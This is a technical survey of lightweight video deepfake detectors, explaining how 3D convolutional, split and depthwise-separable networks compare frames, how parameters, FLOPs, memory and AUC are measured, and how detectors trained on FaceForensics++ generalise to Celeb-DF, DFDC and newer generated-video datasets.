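# Lightweight video deepfake detectors: how they model time cheaply, and what fewer parameters cost in accuracy

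## How a video deepfake detector works and how its size and accuracy are measured

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording altered or generated with AI to impersonate a person. A video deepfake detector is a program, nearly always built around a neural network, that takes a video and returns a score for how likely it is to be fake. Some detectors score single frames and ignore their order. Others are spatio-temporal models, which use both the content of frames and the changes between them, because a fake can look right in every frame and still move unnaturally.

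Early spatio-temporal detectors often compared frames using 3D convolutional networks, whose filters slide over time as well as over the picture. These networks take a lot of computation to run, which matters because there is so much video to check. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) point out in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that forensic experts can examine one high-impact video by hand, but not the hundreds of thousands that people upload every day. Researchers have since proposed many lighter designs, usually claiming that accuracy does not suffer. Checking that claim requires some knowledge of how a detector processes a video and how its size and accuracy are measured.

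### What the fakes are and why some of them flicker

The survey *Deepfake Media Generation and Detection in the Generative AI Era* (Croitoru, Hîji et al., 2024) sorts fakes by how they are made. A face swap puts one person's identity onto another person's head and keeps the second person's expressions and pose. Reenactment keeps the identity and changes the facial movements. Talking-face synthesis produces a speaking face to match a given text or recording. In fully generated video, the whole scene is synthetic, including the background, and the user supplies only a written prompt or a single photograph.

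Typical face-swapping software processes one frame at a time. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe the steps in *Celeb-DF*. The program finds the face and its landmarks (points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth), uses them to turn the face to a standard position, and crops it. An encoder network then compresses the crop into a short code that captures expression but not identity, and a decoder trained on the donor turns the code into the donor's face with the same expression. Finally, the program warps the new face back into place, trims it with a mask and smooths the edges.

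No step in this chain links one frame to the next, so if the landmarks are two pixels off in one frame and correct in the next, the pasted face jumps. Dolhansky and colleagues call such jitter a common telltale sign of a deepfake. One method in their collection produced convincing still images, but the faults were obvious when the video played.

Flicker is a real clue, but a detector cannot count on finding it, because forgers can reduce it and some face swaps show little of it to begin with. Li and colleagues reduced flicker by smoothing the landmark positions over time with a Kalman filter, a standard way of estimating a steady path from noisy measurements. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeeperForensics-1.0*, trained their face-swapping network to keep the motion between frames close to the original. Dolhansky and colleagues found that encoder-decoder swaps often stayed consistent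 over time even though the software processed each frame separately.

The argument is weaker still for fully generated video, where the generator typically produces many frames together or in successive chunks. Such video can also have motion faults, but different ones. In *SynthForensics*, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) trained detectors from scratch on generated video and found that, for most of them, the features that identify generated video overlap little with those that identify manipulated video.

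### From the file to the verdict

A ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames. The program first decodes the video, because a compressed file stores most frames as changes from other frames and the detector takes complete pictures as input.

Next a separate network finds the faces. In *TALL*, a good example of the whole pipeline, Xu, Liang and colleagues use a face finder called MTCNN, keep only the largest face in each frame and add a 30% margin on each side. In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) enlarged the face region by a factor of 1.3 and found that cropping gave better detection than using the whole image. A margin keeps the seam where a swapped face meets the original head. Some pipelines then rotate and scale each crop so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in the same places, as *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) does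 with five landmarks. Careless cropping can harm detection because a real face will jitter if the box moves from frame to frame.

The detector rarely processes all 300 frames. Frame-based detectors commonly use 32 evenly spaced frames. Xu and colleagues instead divide the video into eight segments and take four consecutive frames from each, which also gives 32 frames. A short run of frames that the detector scores together is called a clip. In the ten-second video, the evenly spaced frames are about a third of a second apart. The four frames in a clip span only a tenth of a second, so only they can show a face that jumps from one frame to the next.

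The network gives each clip (or each frame) a score between 0 and 1, and the program averages these into one score for the video. Averaging reduces the effect of occasional errors, but it can also hide a short fake. Suppose someone has altered only one of a video's eight clips, and that clip scores 0.95 while the other seven score 0.10. The average is 0.21. If the program labels videos fake only above a threshold of 0.5, it labels this one real. Croitoru and colleagues list partial synthesis, in which the forger changes only some of the frames, as a separate type of deepfake.

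### Inside the network

A colour picture enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolution slides a filter, a small block of learned numbers often three by three positions wide, across the picture. At every position, it multiplies the numbers beneath the filter by the filter's own and adds up the results. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, whose values are high where the picture resembles the pattern the filter has learned. A layer holds many filters, and their feature maps become the next layer's input channels. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and colour changes, and those in later layers to larger patterns such as an eye.

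A transformer instead cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 196 tokens. In self-attention, the network compares each token with all 196, including itself, to set how much each contributes to the next layer. That takes 196 × 196, or about 38,000, comparisons for one picture. If four frames enter together at full size, the number of tokens quadruples to 784 and the number of comparisons rises sixteenfold, to about 615,000.

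Most teams start with a backbone, the main feature-extracting network, already trained on another task, rather than with random values. That earlier training, called pretraining, usually involves sorting millions of ordinary photographs into categories. The team then trains the network further on real and fake faces. Differences in pretraining make detectors harder to compare. The main comparison by Xu and colleagues used convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, a photograph collection with a thousand categories, and transformers pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K. A gap in accuracy between the two families may therefore partly reflect the difference in pretraining data.

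### Four measures of cost

Papers on lightweight detectors most often report the number of parameters, the learned numbers in the network. At four bytes each, 25 million parameters take up 100 megabytes of storage. Some papers count only the trainable parameters, which change during training, but a device must also store and run the frozen ones.

FLOPs are the number of arithmetic operations in one pass through the network. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation and others count them as two, so published figures for the same network can differ by a factor of two. Activation memory is the memory used by intermediate results, mainly feature maps, excluding the stored parameters. Latency is the time from input to verdict on a specified device.

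A single layer is enough to show how these come apart. Let it have 64 input channels and 64 filters, each three by three positions wide. It has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 parameters, leaving aside a few minor ones. Now apply it to feature maps of two sizes, with each multiply-and-add counted as one operation:

| Size of feature map | Parameters | Operations | Numbers in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
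| 56 × 56 | 36,864 | 116 million | 200,704 |
| 112 × 112 | 36,864 | 462 million | 802,816 |

Doubling the input's height and width doesn't change the number of parameters, but it quadruples both the amount of arithmetic and the size of the output. At four bytes per number, the larger output takes 3.2 megabytes and the filters take 0.15 megabytes.

Whole networks also rank differently by parameter count than by operation count. Xu and colleagues list I3D, a 3D convolutional network, at 25 million parameters and 222.7 billion operations. EfficientNet-B4, an image network, has 19 million parameters but needs only 8.3 billion operations, about a twenty-seventh as many. Swin-B, a transformer, has more than three times as many parameters as I3D but needs about a fifth as many operations.

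Operation counts are safest to compare within one table. Xu and colleagues give 25.5 billion operations for ResNet-50, another standard image network, while the usual figure for one 224-pixel picture is about 4 billion multiply-adds. Counting multiplications and additions separately would only raise the usual figure to about 8 billion, so the number Xu and colleagues give probably covers several pictures or crops.

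Some steps in a detector take time to run but have no parameters. *When Deepfake Detection Meets Graph Neural Network* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector with up to 42.4 times fewer parameters than competing detectors. One of its steps, an eigendecomposition, breaks down a matrix that records how the patches of the video relate to one another. This step adds no parameters, but the computation it requires grows roughly with the cube of the number of patches. Liu and colleagues timed the detector separately and report that it is also faster and uses less memory. The parameter count alone would not establish either.

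Latency depends on the machine, how well the operations run in parallel, and the processing outside the network. In Dolhansky and colleagues' public contest, entries had to process 10,000 ten-second clips on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Most took under ten hours, or less than 3.6 seconds per clip on average. This time includes decoding and face detection, because the entries received video files. A paper's FLOP count for its network normally excludes both.

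### Accuracy, AUC and false positives

Accuracy is the share of videos the detector labels correctly. It can be misleadingly high when a dataset has many more fakes than real videos. FaceForensics++ has four fakes for every real video, so a program that labels every video fake is right 80% of the time on the full set. Accuracy also depends on the score threshold for calling a video fake. The false-positive rate is the share of real videos the detector wrongly calls fake, and it matters most where fakes are rare, as on a large platform.

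AUC, the most common measure in this literature, does without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real video, so 50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. (The letters stand for the area under a curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves.)

Suppose three fakes score 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40 and two real videos score 0.45 and 0.20. There are six ways to pair a fake with a real video, and the fake scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 83%. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses one fake and raises no false alarms, which gives 80% accuracy. With a threshold of 0.3, it catches every fake but flags one of the two real videos. Accuracy is still 80% and the AUC is unchanged, but the false-positive rate has risen from 0 to 50%. Because that difference matters to anyone who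 has to act on the verdicts, *Frequency-aware Discriminative Feature Learning Supervised by Single-Center Loss for Face Forgery Detection* (2021), unlike most papers, also reports a partial AUC, which measures only the part of the curve where false alarms are few.

All these numbers depend on which videos the detector was trained on. In an ordinary test, the training and test videos come from the same collection and the same forging software. In a cross-dataset test, researchers train the detector on one collection and test it on another. The best detector of Xu and colleagues, TALL-Swin, reaches an AUC of 99.87% on FaceForensics++, where it was trained, but 90.79% on Celeb-DF and 76.78% on the DFDC collection. A similar drop occurs with fully generated video. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained I3D on the output of one generator,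 Open-Sora, and it ranked that generator's videos perfectly. On videos from AnimateDiff it scored 46.75%, slightly worse than guessing. The cross-dataset figure is more informative because whoever runs a detector seldom knows what software made the fake.

### The datasets

Most detectors train on FaceForensics++. Rössler and colleagues started from 1,000 YouTube videos, which they screened by hand for nearly front-facing, unobstructed faces, and set aside 140 for validation and 140 for testing. The full version uses four manipulation methods: DeepFakes and FaceSwap, which swap faces, and Face2Face and NeuralTextures, which change expressions. The videos come in a raw version (c0) and two versions compressed with the H.264 codec. Quality loss is hard to see at setting 23 (c23, or HQ for high quality) and severe at setting 40 (c40, or LQ for low quality). A result on FaceForensics++ is hard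 to interpret without the quality level. TALL-Swin's accuracy, for example, is 98.65% on HQ and 92.82% on LQ.

Celeb-DF, made from interviews with 59 celebrities, is the usual cross-dataset test. It often appears as Celeb-DF-v2 because a smaller release with 795 fakes came first. All the fakes in Celeb-DF-v2 come from a single face-swap method. *Celeb-DF++* (2025) extends the dataset to 22 methods and adds reenactment and talking faces.

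The DFDC dataset is larger and more varied. Facebook AI filmed 3,426 paid actors, used 960 of them, and distorted most of the test clips with effects such as blur, overlaid text and face filters. Not all papers test on the same part of the dataset. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2024) uses the 5,000 released test clips and separately reports results on an earlier preview set that other papers use.

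DeeperForensics-1.0 contains studio recordings of 100 actors and uses one face-swap method. Its stated size is 60,000 videos, but Dolhansky and colleagues object that it has only 1,000 distinct fakes without the distorted copies. WildDeepfake takes all its material from the internet. According to the survey *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021), its creators cut the face sequences from 707 videos.

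*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is a recent test for fully generated video, built from five-second shots of one person speaking. The researchers wrote a prompt for each real video with the help of a language model and gave it to seven generators, including Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1.

| Dataset | Year | Real | Fake | Origin of the fakes | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
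| FaceForensics++ | 2019 | 1,000 | 4,000 | Two face-swap and two reenactment methods | Jiang and colleagues |
| Celeb-DF (v2) | 2019 | 590 | 5,639 | One face-swap method | Li and colleagues |
| DFDC | 2020 | 23,654 | 104,500 | Eight methods, mainly face swaps | Dolhansky and colleagues |
| DeeperForensics-1.0 | 2020 | 50,000 | 10,000 | One face-swap method, with distortions | Jiang and colleagues |
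| WildDeepfake | 2020 | 3,805 sequences | 3,509 sequences | Unknown software, from the internet | *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* |
| DF26 | 2026 | 271 | 2,420 | Seven video generators | Shykula and colleagues |

Researchers still commonly test detectors on the datasets from 2019 and 2020. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) tests on FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF, DFDC and about a dozen others. *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026) includes the old datasets only because so many earlier detectors have scores on them, and warns that those scores now have little practical meaning.

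Video generators have changed since the older datasets were made. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors published in 2025 and 2026, all trained on FaceForensics++. The AUC of one spatio-temporal model, DFD-FCG, fell from 94.3% on Celeb-DF++ to 49.8% on DF26, where the best of the nine reached only 69.7%. Old training data explains much of this. When they retrained the best detector on a small set of clips from one recent generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUC rose to 93% or more on three of the four commercial generators, though training on a different generator's clips made it worse on average. Nearly all published comparisons of small and large detectors use the older datasets, which are still useful for comparing two designs under equal conditions but are a poor guide to how either would perform on a video generated this year.

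## Why 3D convolutional networks are expensive

Deepfake researchers borrowed their first 3D convolutional networks from action recognition, the task of identifying what people in a video are doing. A network that scores single frames cannot distinguish opening a door from closing it, so action recognition researchers built networks that compare frames. Comparing frames might also expose a fake face that flickers. The extra computation comes from a small change to the filter, repeated in every layer and over every frame.

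### The arithmetic of one layer

A typical middle layer of a 2D network, with 256 input channels and 256 three-by-three filters, has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights (the parameters that multiply the input). A 3D filter also covers the previous and next frames, which triples the number of weights to 3 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 1,769,472.

A 14 × 14 feature map has 196 positions, and 16 frames of such maps have 3,136. Multiplying positions by weights gives the amount of arithmetic:

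| Layer and input | Weights | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2D, one frame | 589,824 | 0.116 billion |
| 2D, 16 frames one at a time | 589,824 | 1.85 billion |
| 3D, a 16-frame clip | 1,769,472 | 5.55 billion |

The 3D layer does 48 times as much work as the 2D layer does on one frame. But a frame-based detector usually scores more than one frame. If it scores 16, the 2D layer's work grows sixteenfold, and the 3D layer does only three times as much.

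### Why training runs out of memory

Early layers have fewer channels than later ones but much larger feature maps. For example, a 3 × 3 × 3 layer from 64 to 64 channels has 110,592 weights, which take up 0.44 megabytes at 32 bits each. If its output is 112 × 112 over 16 frames, that output contains 64 × 112 × 112 × 16, or 12.8 million, numbers and takes up about 51 megabytes at the same precision, more than a hundred times as much as the weights.

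Training takes more memory than running a finished detector, which can discard each set of maps once the later layers have used it. During training, the program works backwards through the network after each pass to calculate how much every weight contributed to the error. That contribution depends on the numbers the weight multiplied, so the program has to keep each layer's input until the backward pass reaches it. Ten layers with maps of this size would need half a gigabyte for a single clip.

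Training also processes several clips at once, called a batch, and averages their corrections to the weights. With 30 clips in a batch, the maps from that early layer take 1.5 gigabytes. If a batch doesn't fit in memory, developers have to use fewer clips, shorten them, shrink the pictures or buy more hardware. Smaller batches make the corrections noisier. They also make batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each channel by its average and spread across the batch, less reliable.

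In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) halved the number of frames early in one 3D network to save memory. This let them fit 15 clips on each graphics processor, and they note that the larger batches mattered for batch normalisation. They trained their 3D networks on 64 processors and the other networks on 32.

The problem persists on newer hardware. Rashidi, Ali and Rahman (2026), in *Deepfake Detection in Social Media*, report that an 18-layer 3D network used 18 gigabytes of graphics memory with batches of eight clips, each with 16 frames of 128 × 128 pixels. The network's 33 million parameters, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages take up only about half a gigabyte. Feature maps and temporary working space presumably account for most of the rest.

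A 3D network needs more memory than a frame-based detector because it has to hold neighbouring frames together, while the frame-based detector can process one frame, keep the score and free the memory.

### C3D, I3D and R3D

C3D is the simplest of the three designs that deepfake researchers most often borrow. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) compared filters one, three, five and seven frames deep in a small network. Filters three frames deep worked best, and filters one frame deep, which amount to 2D convolution, worked worst. They then built C3D with 3 × 3 × 3 filters throughout and eight convolutional layers, a number they chose to suit the graphics memory of the time. Its input is 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels, and its first layer produces the 51 megabytes of maps described above. Pooling steps between the convolutions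 shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The first pooling step shrinks height and width but not time, to avoid merging the frames too early.

I3D adapts Inception-v1, an image network, to video. Carreira and Zisserman "inflated" its filters by copying each one along the time dimension and dividing the weights by the number of copies, so that a weight of 0.6 becomes, for example, three weights of 0.2. On a video that repeats a single picture, the inflated filter gives the same result as the original, so what the network learned from photographs carries over. Before further training, each filter averages neighbouring frames regardless of their order. The full I3D consists of two such networks, one for colour frames and one for optical flow (an estimate of how each point moves between frames), and averages their predictions. Deepfake detectors often use only the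 colour network.

R3D uses 3D filters in ResNet, a family of image networks with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Tran, Wang and colleagues (2017) built versions with 18 and 34 layers in *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition*. Deepfake work usually uses the 18-layer version, R3D-18.

All three designs use temporal downsampling, which saves computation by reducing the number of time steps in the deeper layers. At three points in R3D-18, the filters move two frames at a time instead of one, so 16 time steps become eight, then four, then two. R3D-18 includes the 256-channel layer from the table above but runs it on four time steps, so the layer needs 1.39 billion multiply-adds instead of 5.55 billion.

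The whole R3D-18 network needs about 41 billion multiply-adds for a 16-frame clip, according to the same calculation with the layer sizes that Tran, Wang and colleagues give. Without temporal downsampling, it would need about 82 billion. The matching 2D network needs about 28 billion in total to process the 16 frames separately, so the 3D network needs about one and a half times as many even with downsampling.

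Temporal downsampling saves computation but may lose some evidence. The last layers of R3D-18 represent the whole clip with two time steps. If a pasted face jumps in one frame and returns to its place in the next, these layers have no information about when the jump happened, or how many times, unless earlier layers recorded it in their channels. In *Spatio-temporal Features for Generalized Detection of Deepfake Videos*, Ganiyusufoglu, Ngô and colleagues (2020) removed the temporal downsampling from R3D-18 so that every layer could learn from all 16 frames, and enlarged the pictures to 224 × 224. By the same arithmetic, the two changes raise the computation to about 330 billion multiply-adds, eight times the original. Their comparisons don't isolate the effect of the downsampling, so the loss of evidence is plausible but unmeasured.

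### Two or three times the parameters, not ten

People often say that 3D networks have ten times as many parameters as 2D ones. For matched designs this is impossible if the filters are three frames deep, because no layer can then have more than three times as many weights. Published counts for matched pairs fall between two and three:

| 2D network | Parameters | 3D counterpart | Parameters | Ratio | Counts from |
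|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.4 million | R3D-18 | 33.4 million | 2.9 | Tran, Wang and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 21 million | R3D-50 | 46 million | 2.2 | Xu and colleagues |
| Two Inception-v1 networks | 12 million | I3D (both networks) | 25 million | 2.1 | Carreira and Zisserman |

The last two ratios are lower because ResNet-50 and Inception-v1 contain many 1 × 1 filters, which mix channels at a single position. The 3D versions of these filters are 1 × 1 × 1, so they have no extra weights.

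The ratio of parameters can be close to ten when the networks being compared have different designs. Carreira and Zisserman list 79 million parameters for a close relative of C3D and 9 million for an image network with a recurrent layer, which reads the frames in order. But roughly 50 million of C3D's parameters are in the two fully connected layers at its end, which have a separate weight for each pair of input and output and contain no 3D filters.

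I3D's parameter count also needs correcting. Xu and colleagues give 25 million for the colour version, but that matches Carreira and Zisserman's figure for the colour and flow networks together. *Deepfake Detection using Spatiotemporal Convolutional Networks* (de Lima, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) counts 12.29 million for the colour network alone, well below ResNet-50's 21 million.

3D convolutional networks are hard to run mainly because they need so much computation and memory. Xu and colleagues list R3D-50 as having about twice the parameters of ResNet-50 but nearly twelve times the operations.

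### What 3D networks achieved on deepfakes

Early results looked excellent. de Lima and colleagues took several networks pretrained on action recognition, then trained and tested them on Celeb-DF. R3D reached an AUC of 99.73% and I3D 97.59%. MC3, a mixed network with 3D filters only in its early layers, reached 99.30% with about a third of R3D's parameters.

Most of the frame-based detectors in de Lima and colleagues' comparison scored between 48% and 66%, but those had trained on other datasets. Of the two that had also trained on Celeb-DF, a simple classifier that used the frequency content of each frame scored 66.8%, and a version of the image network Xception scored 99.2%. R3D scored only about half a point higher than Xception, and even that overstates its advantage, because the paper reports the best test score that each network reached during training.

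Detecting an unfamiliar kind of fake is harder. Ganiyusufoglu and colleagues compared R3D and I3D with Xception and with a recurrent network that reads an image network's features frame by frame. They used FaceForensics++ with a fifth method, a face swap called FaceShifter, and trained each detector five times, leaving out a different method each time. Each of the first five columns below gives the percentage of one method's fakes that each detector caught when that method was left out of training.

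| Detector | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures | FaceShifter | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 21 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 88.4 |
| Recurrent | 71 | 35 | 4 | 8 | 26 | 91.3 |
| R3D | 62 | 75 | 5 | 57 | 56 | 90.9 |
| I3D | 78 | 88 | 13 | 71 | 64 | 85.2 |

Both 3D networks caught far more of the unfamiliar Face2Face, NeuralTextures and FaceShifter fakes than the other two detectors. But the recurrent network beat R3D on DeepFakes. All four detectors missed most of the FaceSwap fakes. Ganiyusufoglu and colleagues conclude that 3D networks generalise best.

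The last column, which averages accuracy on real videos and on fakes of all five kinds, complicates that conclusion. It is calculated by subtracting each detector's reported average drop from its starting accuracy. By this measure the recurrent network comes first and I3D last, because of false alarms. Even when I3D had trained on all five methods, its reported scores imply that it flagged 27 of the 140 real test videos as fake, while R3D flagged nine and Xception none. I3D's success with new fakes therefore comes partly from a greater tendency to label any video fake.

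Ganiyusufoglu and colleagues kept only three frames per second, so a 16-frame clip covered about five seconds. The networks therefore couldn't learn from changes between consecutive frames of the original video.

Rashidi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026, but on weaker evidence. They trained R3D-18 on DeepfakeTIMIT, a small set of face swaps recorded under controlled conditions, and report 94.2% accuracy against 89.7% for Xception. Their set had 588 fakes and only 32 real videos, so labelling every video fake would give 94.8% accuracy on the whole set. The precision and recall they report are consistent with a test set that is about half real. Such a test set would have to be tiny or reuse the same few videos, so the result rests on very few real faces in either case.

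On part of FaceForensics++, their network scored 76.4% without further training, compared with 67.3% for Xception. This is some evidence that using time helps. Despite the paper's title, none of the fakes in these tests had circulated on social media, and the authors list compression during sharing as a possible weakness.

### Do 3D networks neglect time?

Ordinary training rewards correct answers regardless of the evidence used, so a 3D network can use motion but doesn't have to. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Temporal Coherence for More General Video Face Forgery Detection*, argue that faults within a frame, such as the seam around a pasted face, are usually more obvious than faults between frames, such as flicker. A network will then learn the seams and largely ignore the flicker, a tendency known as spatial bias. Since seams and textures vary between forging methods,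 the network will do badly on fakes from new software.

The fully temporal convolutional network (FTCN) is a 50-layer 3D ResNet with the height and width of every filter reduced to one position, leaving only the time dimension. When trained on Face2Face fakes and tested on all four methods in FaceForensics++, it reached an average AUC of 97.5%, compared with 90.3% for the ordinary 3D network.

FTCN also has fewer parameters, which might have prevented it from memorising the training data, but its smaller size doesn't explain the gain. An ordinary 3D network with the same number of parameters scored only 89.6%, and networks whose filters spanned only height or only width scored 77.1% and 83.4%.

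Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *AltFreezing for More General Video Face Forgery Detection*, wanted to keep the spatial filters but stop the network from depending on them. They used a 3D ResNet-50 in which some filters cover only height and width and others only time. AltFreezing holds the spatial filters fixed for 20 training steps while the temporal ones learn, then does the reverse for one step. Layers in neither group learn throughout. The method doesn't change the network's structure, so it adds no computation when the trained network runs.

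The AltFreezing paper also describes making extra fakes from real clips. Dropping or repeating frames creates faults only in time. Blending part of one real clip into another, with the same mask in every frame, creates faults only in space. When trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on Celeb-DF, the plain network had an AUC of 81.8%. AltFreezing raised it to 86.4%, and adding the extra fakes raised it to 89.5%.

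The gain from freezing alone is sensitive to the schedule, though. With ratios of 1:1, 5:1, 10:1 and 30:1 instead of 20:1, the Celeb-DF score was between 82.1% and 83.4%, barely above the plain network. Wang and colleagues compared the ratios on the test datasets, so 86.4% is probably somewhat optimistic.

Their results also raise doubts about the explanation. They tested networks on two artificial sets, one with faults only in time and one with faults only in space, without using the extra fakes in training:

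| Network | AUC, faults only in time | AUC, faults only in space |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 3D ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 71.5 |
| FTCN | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| 3D ResNet-50 with AltFreezing | 80.6 | 84.5 |

The plain network did better on the first set than on the second, which suggests that it didn't neglect time. It also narrowly beat FTCN, which was designed to detect temporal faults. AltFreezing improved detection of spatial faults by 13 points but of temporal faults by only 4.

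Ganiyusufoglu and colleagues found further evidence that R3D compares frames, at least when trained on the DFDC dataset. They altered the frames of 95 real test videos, chosen for their movement. Shuffling the frames raised R3D's error on these videos, measured as log-loss, from 0.32 to 0.65, and mirroring every second frame raised it to 1.66. The recurrent network's error hardly changed in either case.

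These results better fit a weaker claim, that ordinary training does little to make a plain 3D network learn more evidence once it has learned the quirks of the four forging methods in FaceForensics++, because it already reaches 99.3% on that dataset. Some of those quirks may be temporal as well as spatial. Zheng and colleagues found that an ordinary 3D ResNet-50 grouped the fakes by forging method, even though its only training labels were "real" and "fake", while FTCN mixed them together much more. Restricting what the network can learn, or forcing it to learn in turns, makes it pick up evidence that carries over to other fakes. The experiments support that effect more firmly than they support the claim that 3D networks specifically miss temporal evidence.

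Even with these remedies, 3D networks need a lot of computing resources. FTCN's first layer has 960 weights, but its output takes up 411 megabytes per clip because the layer keeps the full 224 × 224 resolution for 32 frames. Shorter clips would save memory but reduce accuracy. Zheng and colleagues measured an average AUC for FTCN of 87.7% with eight frames, 96.4% with 16, 97.5% with 32 and 97.9% with 64.

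A more recent remedy, from Chu, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Reduced Spatial Dependency for More General Video-level Deepfake Detection*, makes four altered copies of each clip by changing the colours, blanking out a patch, flipping or cropping. It flips or crops every frame in a clip identically, so the motion stays coherent. Each copy goes through its own FTCN-style network, and a further module learns to keep what the four outputs have in common, which should be the evidence from motion. Compared with a single branch, the method raises the AUC from 86.4% to 88.5% on Celeb-DF and from 72.5% to 76.2% on DFDC, but running four networks takes roughly four times the computation. Changing how a single network is trained, as Wang and colleagues did, suits a small detector better. They reported a slightly higher Celeb-DF score, 89.5%, although differences in face cropping and training make a one-point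 gap hard to interpret.

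## Cheaper ways to compare neighbouring frames inside a convolutional network

Changing how a network trains does not make its 3D filters any cheaper to run. Other researchers have redesigned the filters, or gone back to 2D filters and found another way to bring neighbouring frames together. The middle layer with 256 input and 256 output channels shows how much each change saves. These figures are for 16 frames of 14 × 14 feature maps:

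| Version of the layer | Weights | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| Full 3D | 1,769,472 | 5.55 billion |
| Split into space and time | 786,432 | 2.47 billion |
| 2D with shifted channels | 589,824 | 1.85 billion |
| Depthwise-separable 3D | 72,448 | 0.23 billion |

### Splitting a filter into space and time

The smallest change replaces each 3 × 3 × 3 filter with two smaller ones in sequence. A 1 × 3 × 3 filter covers height and width within one frame, then a 3 × 1 × 1 filter combines the results at a single position across three frames. With 256 channels throughout, the spatial filters have 589,824 weights in total and the temporal filters have 196,608.

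The split layer can express less than a full 3D layer, which has a separate spatial pattern for every output channel in each of the three frames, 768 in all. The split layer has only 256 spatial patterns, and every output channel has to combine its response from those. It can still detect an edge moving to the right by combining a pattern for an edge on the left in one frame with patterns for an edge in the centre and on the right in the next two.

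Splitting also does nothing for activation memory. The spatial half produces its own set of feature maps, which add to the total during training.

The best-known split network, R(2+1)D, doesn't save parameters. Tran and colleagues, who introduced it alongside R3D, wanted to compare the two at equal size, so they widened the middle of each split layer until it had as many weights as the matching R3D layer. For the 256-channel layer, their formula gives 576 middle channels, which brings both versions to 1,769,472 weights. At equal size, R(2+1)D had lower error on both training and test videos, especially with 34 layers. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the extra nonlinear step between the two halves of each split layer, and to space and time being easier to learn separately.

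The split made almost no difference to accuracy on deepfakes. On Celeb-DF, de Lima and colleagues measured 98.07% accuracy for R(2+1)D, which has 31.3 million parameters, and 98.26% for R3D, which has 33.2 million. MC3 reached 97.49% with 11.5 million. It has fewer parameters because it uses 2D filters in its later layers, which have the most channels and so the most weights.

Despite its small size, MC3 needs slightly more computation than R3D-18. The layer sizes Tran and colleagues give imply about 43 billion multiply-adds per clip for MC3 and 41 billion for R3D-18. MC3's 2D layers do not reduce the number of time steps, so its later layers process all 16 frames.

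A more recent detector, *STA-3D* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), does use splitting to save parameters. It starts from S3D, a version of I3D with split filters, and removes one step of temporal downsampling to preserve more of the timing. It has 7.96 million parameters, compared with I3D's 12.29 million. It needs 10.7 billion operations for eight frames, 21.4 billion for 16 and 42.9 billion for 32. Memory use grows at the same rate, from 1.5 to 3.0 to 6.0 gigabytes, apparently for 64 clips at a time.

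STA-3D also has an attention module, which strengthens some parts of the feature maps and weakens others. The module works on pairs of dimensions, such as time and height. For each pair, it summarises the other dimensions by their average and maximum, runs one small filter over the summary and uses the output as weights. It has 96 parameters, while a common alternative, the squeeze-and-excitation block, would need about 131,000.

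The module is cheap, but it doesn't help much either. These are accuracies on FaceForensics++, averaged over three quality levels:

| Frames | With attention | Without attention |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93.02 | 94.25 |
| 16 | 97.06 | 96.95 |
| 32 | 96.94 | 95.91 |

With 16 frames, the setting that Wang, Lei and colleagues chose, the module raises the average score by 0.1 percentage points. It helps on heavily compressed video (94.40% with the module, 93.10% without) and hurts slightly on HQ video. Most of the performance comes from the pretrained S3D backbone.

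*STA-3D* performs much worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. After training on FaceForensics++, it reached an AUC of 69.24% on the DFDC preview set and 59.64% on Celeb-DF, where two older detectors in the same comparison scored 73.7% and 76.5%.

SPNet, the network in *An Efficient Deep Video Model For Deepfake Detection* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), extracts spatial features and then temporal features, as R(2+1)D does, but then concatenates them. Later layers therefore receive both what each frame looks like and how it compares with its neighbours. Such a block can also be smaller. If the spatial and temporal steps each supplied 128 of the 256 output channels, the layer would have 344,064 weights, less than half as many as the plain split. The abstract claims high accuracy with less computation and fewer parameters than other video models, but gives no figures for these claims and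 no cross-dataset result.

### Filtering one channel at a time

Most of the weights in a convolution come from connecting every input channel to every output channel. A depthwise-separable layer compares neighbouring positions and mixes channels in two separate steps. First, each of the 256 channels gets its own 3 × 3 × 3 filter, which takes 27 × 256 = 6,912 weights. A 1 × 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the channels at each position, with 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights. The total is 72,448, about a twenty-fourth of the full 3D layer and an eighth of the ordinary 2D one.

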